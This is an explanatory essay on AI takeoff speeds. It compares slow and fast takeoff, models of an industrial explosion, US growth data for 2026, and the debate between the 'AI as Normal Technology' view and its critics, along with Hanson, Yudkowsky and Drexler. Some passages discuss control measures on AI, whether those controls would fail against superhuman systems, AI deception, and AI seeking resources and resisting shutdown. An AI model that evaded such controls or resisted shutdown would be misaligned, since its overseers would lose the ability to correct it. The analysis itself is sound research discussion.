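Paul Christiano gave the growth account its standard definition. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects a slow takeoff, meaning the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. In a fuller version, which the research group AI Impacts quotes, he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, the world economy takes 23 years to double. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that rate, it would double in about 16 years.

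"Slow" here means that two decades of growth happen in four years, possibly followed by a year in which output doubles again. Bostrom had used "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries. Christiano mainly claims that weaker AI systems will have already radically changed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI.

Whether a takeoff counts as slow depends on how fast AI output grows. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on GDP until it was almost transformative. A reply in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* puts the dividing line at AI output growing about threefold per year. The table shows why, assuming that human output stays constant and AI output adds to it. Year 5 is the first year in which total output doubles.

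| Year | Total growth if AI output triples yearly | Total growth if AI output rises tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

AI output grows at a constant rate in both columns. In the tripling case, total output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this case just meets Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. In the tenfold case, total output rises by only about an eighth before the year in which it doubles.

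### Feedback through chips and robots

AI can get more computing power from better chips or from more chips. The research organisation Forethought treats these as two feedback loops, separate from the software loop. In the first, AI designs better chips and chip-making equipment, and the new chips run more AI. In the second, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the power stations and suppliers they need. Each cycle of the second loop takes much longer than a software improvement because it requires putting up buildings and installing machines.

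In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that a second factory of the same kind requires no new ideas, whereas software research has to keep finding improvements. They describe an "industrial explosion" with three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines build copies of themselves without people, and finally manufacturers assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss a case for weekly doubling times.

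A firm that keeps adding machines without adding workers gets less extra output from each new machine. But if machines can do the workers' jobs, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital, as Tom Davidson explains in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years.

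In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast this loop could run. He used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it holds. He replaced human labour with robots and computer chips, which these industries also produce. He then used a method from von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

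In the calculation, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consume half the output, it doubles every 20 months. The calculation assumes no new technology or superintelligence. Growth is fast because the economy can reinvest most of what it makes, whereas today extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

Robots needn't be very cheap for this to happen. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces one worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

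Binder's estimate depends on AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and he says current systems aren't close. He also assumes this AI could operate machinery well enough for every job in construction, mining and manufacturing. He argues that the real-time control and spatial reasoning needed for all remote work would carry over to robots. That is plausible, but it would have to be demonstrated with robots in a great many workplaces. Until then, the one-year figure is an estimate of what an automated economy could do and is little help in predicting when one will exist.

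He expects a few tasks that resist automation to matter less than people think. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Thorstad's bottleneck objection uses the same arithmetic, which does limit growth, but an economy twenty times larger would be transformative even if growth then stopped.

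The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the models behind these forecasts are highly sensitive to how output scales with capital. If output rises slightly less than in proportion to capital, growth eventually slows, and if it rises slightly more, output grows toward infinity. This is the same kind of borderline as r = 1 in the models of AI research.

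The objection is a good reason to doubt predictions of infinite output, but a weaker reason to doubt predictions of upheaval. Suppose output grows with the 0.9 power of capital, and capital doesn't wear out and starts out doubling every year. After growing a thousandfold, capital would still be doubling every two years.

### Automating ordinary work or automating research

Automating ordinary work may add more to growth than automating research, as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. US output per hour rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that public research accounted for about the same, so research explains roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more capital, and the rest from things like better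 management and learning on the job.

They also argue that automating ordinary jobs should be worth far more than automating research, because the US spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

These figures describe the past contribution of a limited number of human researchers and don't show what would happen if that number rose a thousandfold. Growth accounting also attributes to capital the growth from machines that firms bought only because research had made them worth having. Erdil and Barnett consider the possibility that research drives all the growth that more capital and labour don't explain. In that case, a 1% increase in research spending would still raise output by only about half as much as a 1% increase in labour.

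They also expected AI to take over much ordinary work before it could do a researcher's entire job. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argued that AI able to do the entire job could therefore do most other jobs too.

For AI research, this prediction looks worse in late 2026 than when they made it. AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories, and METR thinks this is a large part of why Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026) reports that most US firms, by contrast, use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on the labour market look small and mixed. AI research happens mostly on computers, so medical science was probably a poor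 guide to it. The prediction may still be right for laboratory science, and the argument about where most of the economic value lies is unaffected.

People can doubt an intelligence explosion and still forecast extreme growth. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu say they find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to eventually double every year or two. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation.

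### Growth and productivity in 2026

The US figure of 4.3% is high but doesn't establish a trend. Growth was 2.2% in the previous quarter, a rate at which the economy would double in 32 years instead of 16. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows quarterly rates ranging from 0.1% to 4.3% since early 2025. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is closer to what AI should change. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first official estimate for the third quarter, an annual growth rate of 3.6%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December, raised this to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Growth over a full year was much smaller, at 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*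 and 2.4% after the December revision. The average since 1947 is 2.2%.

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle (2.3% a year against 1.5%), but Carollo and colleagues think the pickup probably comes from things that happened before generative AI spread. They finished most of their analysis in June, so they could have missed a recent change. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* also gives reason for caution, citing a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. The measure tracks how much output grows beyond what extra labour and capital explain, after removing the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder.

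AI's clearest economic effect so far is the building of data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects US investment of about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. At 3.6% of GDP a year, that would be larger relative to the economy than the railway, electrification or telecommunications booms.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the AI buildout had raised the level of US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards US output. The 0.3% built up over roughly two years, so it added little more than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Including the effects of the stock-market boom brings the total increase in GDP to about 0.6%. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic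 model and left out any productivity gains from AI, which he thinks are "debatable and not large".

An industrial explosion would need AI to increase the production of robots and other machines, and there is little sign of this so far in US statistics. Spending on factory construction fell by 22% over the past year, and manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1%. US figures could miss some of the growth, though, because many AI chips come from abroad.

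### Whether flat output can refute a laboratory takeoff

Flat output statistics are good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed production, but weak evidence about what is happening inside AI companies. A laboratory that uses its own model to design the next one may not increase its sales for months, and in the tenfold case above, growth looks ordinary until two years before output doubles.

GDP can also understate a change that has already spread. Suppose AI lowers the price of goods that make up half the cost of a $100 basket. The basket would cost $55 if those goods became ten times cheaper, and just over $50 if they became ten thousand times cheaper. Output measured with this basket would differ little between the two cases.

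Yudkowsky mainly expects a more extreme outcome, in which growth stays ordinary until a superintelligence kills everyone, and no acceleration ever appears in GDP. No economic statistic could refute this in advance. People who believe in a laboratory takeoff therefore need to say what they expect to see in laboratories, such as shorter generation times and a rising share of research done without humans.

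Flat output is a more serious problem for Christiano's account, because it predicts large economic effects before powerful AI. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. World output is very unlikely to complete a four-year doubling by then, since that requires average growth of about 19% a year and growth in 2026 has been far lower. If the forecast is right, the takeoff can still be slow by Christiano's definition, but only if such AI takes several more years to produce a one-year doubling. Binder's study of the transition suggests that this delay is realistic, because the economy would begin with few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them.

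### What people would see beforehand

Binder expects the first few years to look like an investment boom. Robot makers would outbid other firms for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise, and factories may even hire more people for a while. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in two. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to roughly tens of millions a year within a few years.

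Total output would give a much later warning. In Hanson's example of a transition, the new mode first becomes noticeable when it raises the growth rate by 6%, from 3% to about 3.2%. Nobody could distinguish that from an ordinary good year. Within six years of that point, the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Governments that want early warning would do better to track robot production, electricity capacity, machine tool orders and chip factory construction.

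Erdil and Barnett expect ordinary workers to notice the effects of AI well before growth becomes explosive, because several waves of automation will have put many of them out of work. They conclude that people planning for transformative AI should not assume public opinion will stay as it is. A policy that looks politically impossible now may become popular during the first large wave of job losses, so it would help to have workable proposals ready.

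The speed of takeoff also affects how to prepare for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a fast takeoff, the first company to build transformative AI controls what happens, so it matters most to solve the technical problems beforehand. In a slower one, many companies and governments make decisions over several years, so being able to influence them becomes more important. Countries would also have to prepare for rivals gaining a lead. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before an otherwise equal rival will have four times the rival's industrial capacity, which it could use to make weapons. An agreement about who builds automated factories, and how fast, would be much easier to reach before one country has that lead.

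## AI as normal technology

Faster AI research and automated factories both increase what people could do with AI, but they don't determine how soon hospitals, courts and banks use it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, April 2025) argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because its effects will come only with diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. On this account, Sufficiency is false even if Returns is true, because however fast laboratories improved AI, most of the world would still change only as fast as people and institutions do.

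Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice to treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control. In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology. The guide reduces the thesis to the claim that a long chain of events connects a more capable model to any effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it.

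### Four stages and what slows them

The chain has four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Limited computing power, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Unreliable models, costly mistakes, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
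| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, laws and norms change to suit it | Reorganising firms, passing laws, and getting many parties to move together |

The limits on invention are the least certain. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They also point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is evidence against a tight limit on invention. But Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument would hold even if progress in methods could speed up without limit.

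Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for about 20 years. Both improved through feedback, but Waymo had to get its feedback from careful trials on real roads. Good test results can also mislead. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

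Adoption figures often count people who have tried a product, however little they use it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5–3.5% of working hours involved it. According to the guide, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose a "thinking" model on any given day, nearly a year after OpenAI added them.

Electricity took the longest to diffuse. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for a motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to require the same kind of reorganisation, sector by sector.

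The obvious objection to the comparison with electricity is that people can get AI through a website, without waiting for new wiring. The guide accepts that this removes one delay. It adds that AI therefore feels much faster than earlier technologies, because people have to decide whether to use each new capability on the day it appears, though they usually decide not to.

### Intelligence, power and control

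Kapoor and Narayanan reject a common argument for superintelligence that depends on ranking species on a single scale, with future AI far above humans. They think no such scale exists and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI on its own and people working with AI. They expect the people to keep up, except in games like chess.

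"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In its view, human experts are already close to the limit that chance imposes on forecasting.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that humans could lose control of AI in two steps. AI first gains capability and turns it into power, then uses that power against human interests. People who expect superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could prevent the first step, so they focus on alignment, or giving AI goals that agree with human ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to stop it from turning into power. For example, a bank whose model predicts prices better than any trader could still cap the size of each trade,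 give the model no access to other accounts, and halt trading automatically after a large loss.

Other industries already use many such controls, including audits, monitoring, reversible actions, and simple systems that supervise complicated ones. Kapoor and Narayanan don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon start approving them without checking. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

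Firms would need a reason to keep these controls when removing them is cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and leads the market, while Cruise and Uber were less careful and failed. They admit that carelessness did not lead to failure in social media, partly because nobody could easily trace a harm to a particular company's algorithm. Much office work is more like social media in this respect. If a model gives slightly worse advice on thousands of loans, there is no obvious event like a crash to reveal the problem.

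### What the thesis allows

In this view, a "normal" technology can still have large and unpredictable effects. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they worry about mass job losses in some occupations, concentrated power and democratic decline. The guide notes that AI companions and the mental-health problems linked to flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted, did not happen.

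*AI as normal technology* also does not predict that AI capabilities will stop improving. It describes a world with AI "far more advanced" than today's and leaves open what comes after. It rejects the idea that AI will far exceed people who have AI of their own. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses a future in which chief executives leave many decisions to AI, including high-level strategy. It suggests that the word "normal" invites misunderstanding, as it surely does if it covers such a future.

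The normal-technology thesis is hard to test with benchmarks. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them moved towards the thesis, but Narayanan and Kapoor called this a mistake because a single model's strength or weakness is not evidence either way. Better tests are whether important work changes within years or takes decades, and whether harms arrive only after people have put AI to use. In their guide to the thesis, they make one dated prediction, that the world of 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

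### Resilience and restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan advocate policies that build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They argue against nonproliferation, which limits who may build or obtain powerful AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model often can't detect whether a task is harmful. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. Because a model that refused every such request would be useless to honest people, the paper recommends putting the main defences downstream of the model, in spam filters, safer browsers and staff training. It recommends defending against engineered diseases in the same way, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

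Kapoor and Narayanan added to this argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson largely agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They replied that nuclear nonproliferation works, to the extent that it does, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no equivalent, because the basic methods are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to license models, then restrict downloads, and perhaps eventually control what researchers may publish.

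Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose every restriction. They regard US export controls on chips as modest, and they think testing models before release could help by giving defenders time. They think an intervention needs more justification if it addresses harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies that didn't cause them, or bypasses the legislature.

Proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology use software security as their main precedent. Tools that anyone could download have found security flaws at superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders had deeper access to their own systems and could fix the flaws they found. The transition was still rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

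"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that resilience is hard to put into practice. It needs legislation, money and cooperation from many agencies and private organisations, and the US federal government is not good at this. Restricting a few companies is much easier to organise. The AI Futures Project also doubts that wide availability helps governments respond to emergencies. After a terrorist attack, for example, a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The legal review site Jotwell notes that the paper's argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

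### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The reply's most important point is about who has to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan draw much of their evidence from cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, but in *AI 2027* only the AI companies, governments and the military matter much. The companies face little regulation and use their own models immediately, so if an intelligence explosion can happen inside them, slow adoption by hospitals won't prevent it.

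Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the bottlenecks lie outside AI systems, so better technical design can't remove them. In a May 2025 essay, they gave the example that no AI, however able, can replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people. This answer is good for medicine, but weaker for work that a company can do entirely on its own computers, and weaker still for the military, which they left out of their analysis.

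The two sides also draw different conclusions from data on doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that AI spreads fast because individuals can bring it to work without asking anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Neither figure measures how often doctors changed a treatment because of an AI's answer, which would be better evidence of diffusion.

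The AI Futures Project replies that self-driving cars took two decades because current AI learns inefficiently. Some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. Future AI might need as little, which would remove much of the delay. But proving that a driver is safe is a different problem from learning to drive. If people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, even a perfect car would have to drive about 300 million miles without one before anybody could be 95% confident that it was safer. Better learning doesn't shorten that test, although good simulations might.

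The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why human ability should be near the limit of what is possible. Forecasting improved greatly after the political scientist Philip Tetlock began measuring it in the 1980s and later identified unusually good forecasters. Anyone who had declared a limit beforehand would have been wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they never meant a fixed limit, since people improve as their tools do. So the disagreement is about whether people still add anything once AI is good enough. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people no longer do in chess. They have given reasons to think forecasting is different, but less reason to think most other work is.

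The AI Futures Project thinks controls will be valuable while AI is close to human level but will fail against anything far more capable. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password protects you from ordinary criminals but nothing protects you if Israel's intelligence agency wants your data. Spy agencies therefore worry about their own staff's loyalty as well as about locks. Kapoor and Narayanan call deception by AI an engineering problem, and note that defenders can detect it by looking inside a model and using other AI. Their confidence depends on their claim that AI won't greatly surpass people equipped with AI. If that claim fails, the case for control without alignment is much weaker.

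Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, unlike nuclear war, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, with the middle half of their estimates of its probability before 2050 ranging from 16% to 40%. It adds that in early March 2020 some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about. This is a fair point, since uncertainty about whether a risk is zero is no reason to treat it as zero, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't quite recommend that. They want research to reduce the uncertainty, and they argue that defences against misuse would also help against a misaligned AI.

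*AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this wouldn't mean AI will stay like earlier technologies. The argument is correct, and it limits what a few years of slow adoption can prove. Still, the dispute is narrower than the titles suggest. The AI Futures Project regards Kapoor and Narayanan as "maybe 75% allies", and both sides want companies to disclose more, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

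### Kapoor and Narayanan's work in 2026

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's recent research is about the gap between what a model can do once and what it does dependably. In February 2026, they published work on AI agents which found that average accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. The same month, with Justin Curl, they applied their framework to law and argued that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. One reason, which the guide also mentions, is competition. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as much, each has more to read and answer.

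Kapoor and Narayanan have also changed how they want people to measure AI. Many benchmarks now quickly stop being useful, so they and several colleagues propose "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one long, realistic task and closely study what it does. In May the group examined Google's announcement that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had not released it, the code or the logs. Even so, the group counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to finish a book on the framework in late 2026.

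### Scientists with more ideas than tests

Science should be a good test of the thesis, because AI can suggest hypotheses quickly but somebody still has to run the experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the need for experiments to slow discoveries about people and societies in particular. Testing a drug or an economic policy on people has social costs, and they think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly.

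Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight. If AI helps it think of 20 and test ten, it has twice as many hypotheses but tests only a quarter more, and its backlog grows by ten a month instead of two. Progress would therefore look much greater if measured by hypotheses than by results.

But the backlog could shrink quickly if robots or better simulations speed up testing. The AI Futures Project also thinks AI might learn about society without many new experiments. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and an AI that learned efficiently enough might learn a good deal of social science from them. Conversations would help much less with medicine, because they can't show what an untested drug does to patients.

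### Laboratory results that matter at once

A hypothetical case from cryptography fits the thesis much less well. Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a weakness in a common encryption method. Online shopping and banking depend on encryption, so everyone who relied on that method would have a reason to replace it as soon as they heard about it.

The guide says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. In this case there would be no product, customer or reorganised firm, yet the result would matter immediately. The claim could still hold if the laboratory's own tests counted as deployment, but deployment would then no longer involve the delays that make the account reassuring.

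The response would fit the account better than the discovery does. Organisations would have to install a safer method, which would happen at the pace of institutions. Preparing one in advance would speed this up and is a form of resilience. The company might also keep the details secret for a while to give defenders time. Kapoor and Narayanan are warier of lasting controls, and cite encryption as one example. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, before court rulings and executive action undid the restrictions. The worry in the hypothetical case is that slow diffusion makes people less safe if a laboratory can find a weakness in weeks but the repair takes years.

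### Cyberattacks and the speed of defence

The early internet is a precedent for defending against a new kind of attack. Worms, programs that spread by themselves through networks, caused billions of dollars of damage. Defenders paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically, installed fixes more reliably, and made browsers and operating systems safer, rather than restricting access to computers.

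This supports resilience, because defences of this kind help whichever AI model an attacker uses. Attackers can also download open models, so restricting the leading companies would stop only some attackers. Better checks on who buys access might stop others, so controls on the companies would still be of some use.

But if AI makes attacks easier to launch, many more can succeed even if defences stop nearly all of them. If good practice blocks 99% of attempts, and attempts rise from 1,000 to 10,000, successful break-ins rise from 10 to 100.

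Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. Their account of slow economic change is therefore compatible with a sudden rise in attacks. Their optimism about defence is harder to justify, because a hospital has to go through that adoption process to defend itself.

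AI can help defenders find security flaws, but someone still has to fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan call industry efforts such as OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. They want experts to use AI to probe the defences of schools, hospitals and small businesses, as well as those of technology companies. A government that relies on resilience would need to know how long fixes take to reach small hospitals and town councils, and to pay for the staff who install them.

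## Intelligence that grows as a society of many minds

Under the Unity assumption, only one AI system, or one laboratory's systems, improves during takeoff. Several writers instead expect improvement to come from many AI systems, companies and people that trade, compete and learn from one another. Growth could still be very fast in this view. These writers disagree with the singularity model mostly about who ends up with power, and therefore about what people should try to make safe.

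### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected "FOOM". In a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he describes it as a local jump in capability that takes weeks or hours and leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around.

Hanson (2008), in *AI Go Foom*, understood the reasoning to be that a machine can improve faster than people can because it can rewrite its own code and redesign its hardware, and that whatever grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts.

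Astral Codex Ten describes Hanson's alternative as similar to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invented technologies that others then built on. Such a takeoff need not be slow, because Hanson expects the economy's doubling time to become very short.

Whether intelligence grows in one mind or across many depends mainly on whether improvements spread. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead. He answered that knowledge crosses borders, so China could grow at 8% a year by importing what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because no human genes reached the chimpanzees.

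| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different for projects to trade improvements | Similar enough to trade code and methods freely |
| Discoveries | Projects keep them secret | Owners earn more by selling them widely |
| Source of improvement | The leading AI's work on itself | Mostly the world economy of AIs and researchers |
| Small leads | Grow until the leader can restrict its rivals | Stay small, because laggards catch up cheaply |
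| Result | One AI in control | A lot of trade and no global coordination |

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local case, mainly because he expected very high returns to self-improvement, which would magnify small leads. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path three months behind and can't copy anything. The leader is about 19% more capable if capability doubles every year, but about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. The Unity assumption therefore depends partly on Returns.

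He also conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas, which made him take the global case more seriously. The evidence since then is mixed. Leading developers use broadly similar methods, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best, which favours Hanson. But the companies keep much of their research secret and use their own models first, and a lag of a few months would matter more if generation times fell to weeks.

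### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the idea of a single self-improving machine is unnecessary. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", where a service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use all of it to translate the text and would stop when the translation was finished.

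His argument that services could automate AI research is short:

1. Progress in AI lets people automate more and more human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Progress in AI will therefore automate more and more of AI research.

AI research includes inventing training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a machine that can do everything. A different system could do each one without modifying itself, and every system would benefit when another produced a better tool. The services these systems provide would include developing new services. Drexler considers this equivalent to general intelligence, because general intelligence is the ability to acquire new abilities.

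He also separates learning from performance. Children seem intelligent because of what they can learn, and experts because of what they can do. In people the two go together, but a company can train a model, freeze it, and test it before anyone uses it.

Drexler thinks the pace of automated research has "no obvious limits", so he doesn't predict a slow takeoff. He rejects Unity but leaves Returns open. He also warns that services could help people with bad intentions, make dangerous agents easier to build, and bring ordinary AI risks sooner than people expect.

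Large language models have weakened part of this account. Drexler imagined specialised systems, but a single general model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He later acknowledged that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. His picture of how people would organise AI has held up better. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with realising before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services. However, Unity would still hold if one company owned all the services that do AI research.

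Drexler's recent work is more about control. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published on AI Prospects, synthesises two years of his articles and treats intelligence as a resource that people can direct. It proposes "agency architectures", modelled on how large organisations run projects like a Moon landing. Several AI models propose competing plans, and people choose among them with advice from other models. Specialised systems then carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets, while other systems monitor the results.

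He expects such systems to lack a drive for survival, because developers select models for how well they do tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for staying alive. He accepts that an AI with open-ended goals would probably seek resources and resist shutdown, but regards such goals as a design choice. Some people will choose them, however. If a company tells a group of agents to keep increasing its profits, the group has an open-ended goal even if each agent's task is limited.

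Drexler also argues that AI could give rival powers more reason to cooperate. Suppose that resources could grow a thousandfold and that each doubling of a country's resources is equally valuable to it. A country with half the total would gain about 12 times as much from that growth as from raising its share from 50% to 90%, so it would have little reason to risk the growth by going to war for a larger share. But it might still fear that a rival would use its resources to attack, so Drexler wants ways to verify that weapons are defensive.

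### The plural intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make a broader claim. They work with a Google research team on the nature of intelligence, and they think the picture of one giant mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". Their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is relational. It has many dimensions and arises between minds, so even "human-level" is unclear, because much of what people can do depends on other people.
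2. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law let institutions plan beyond a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.
3. AI continues this sequence. Language models learn from the record of human communication, and models trained to reason appear to hold debates with themselves.
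4. The next leap will therefore also be social. Billions of people will work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and later trillions, in constantly changing groups. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give the copies different parts, and combine their answers.

The history doesn't establish that the next leap must be social, because the pattern may reflect a limit that AI doesn't have. Human brains have changed little since before farming, so organisation and tools were almost the only things that could improve. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that people invented science without being able to redesign their brains, whereas an AI might redesign itself completely. Organisation also needs capable members, and Yudkowsky argued that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little.

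Still, the history shows that better organisation can produce enormous gains without better brains. A much better way to organise existing AI models could have a similar effect, even if the models stopped improving.

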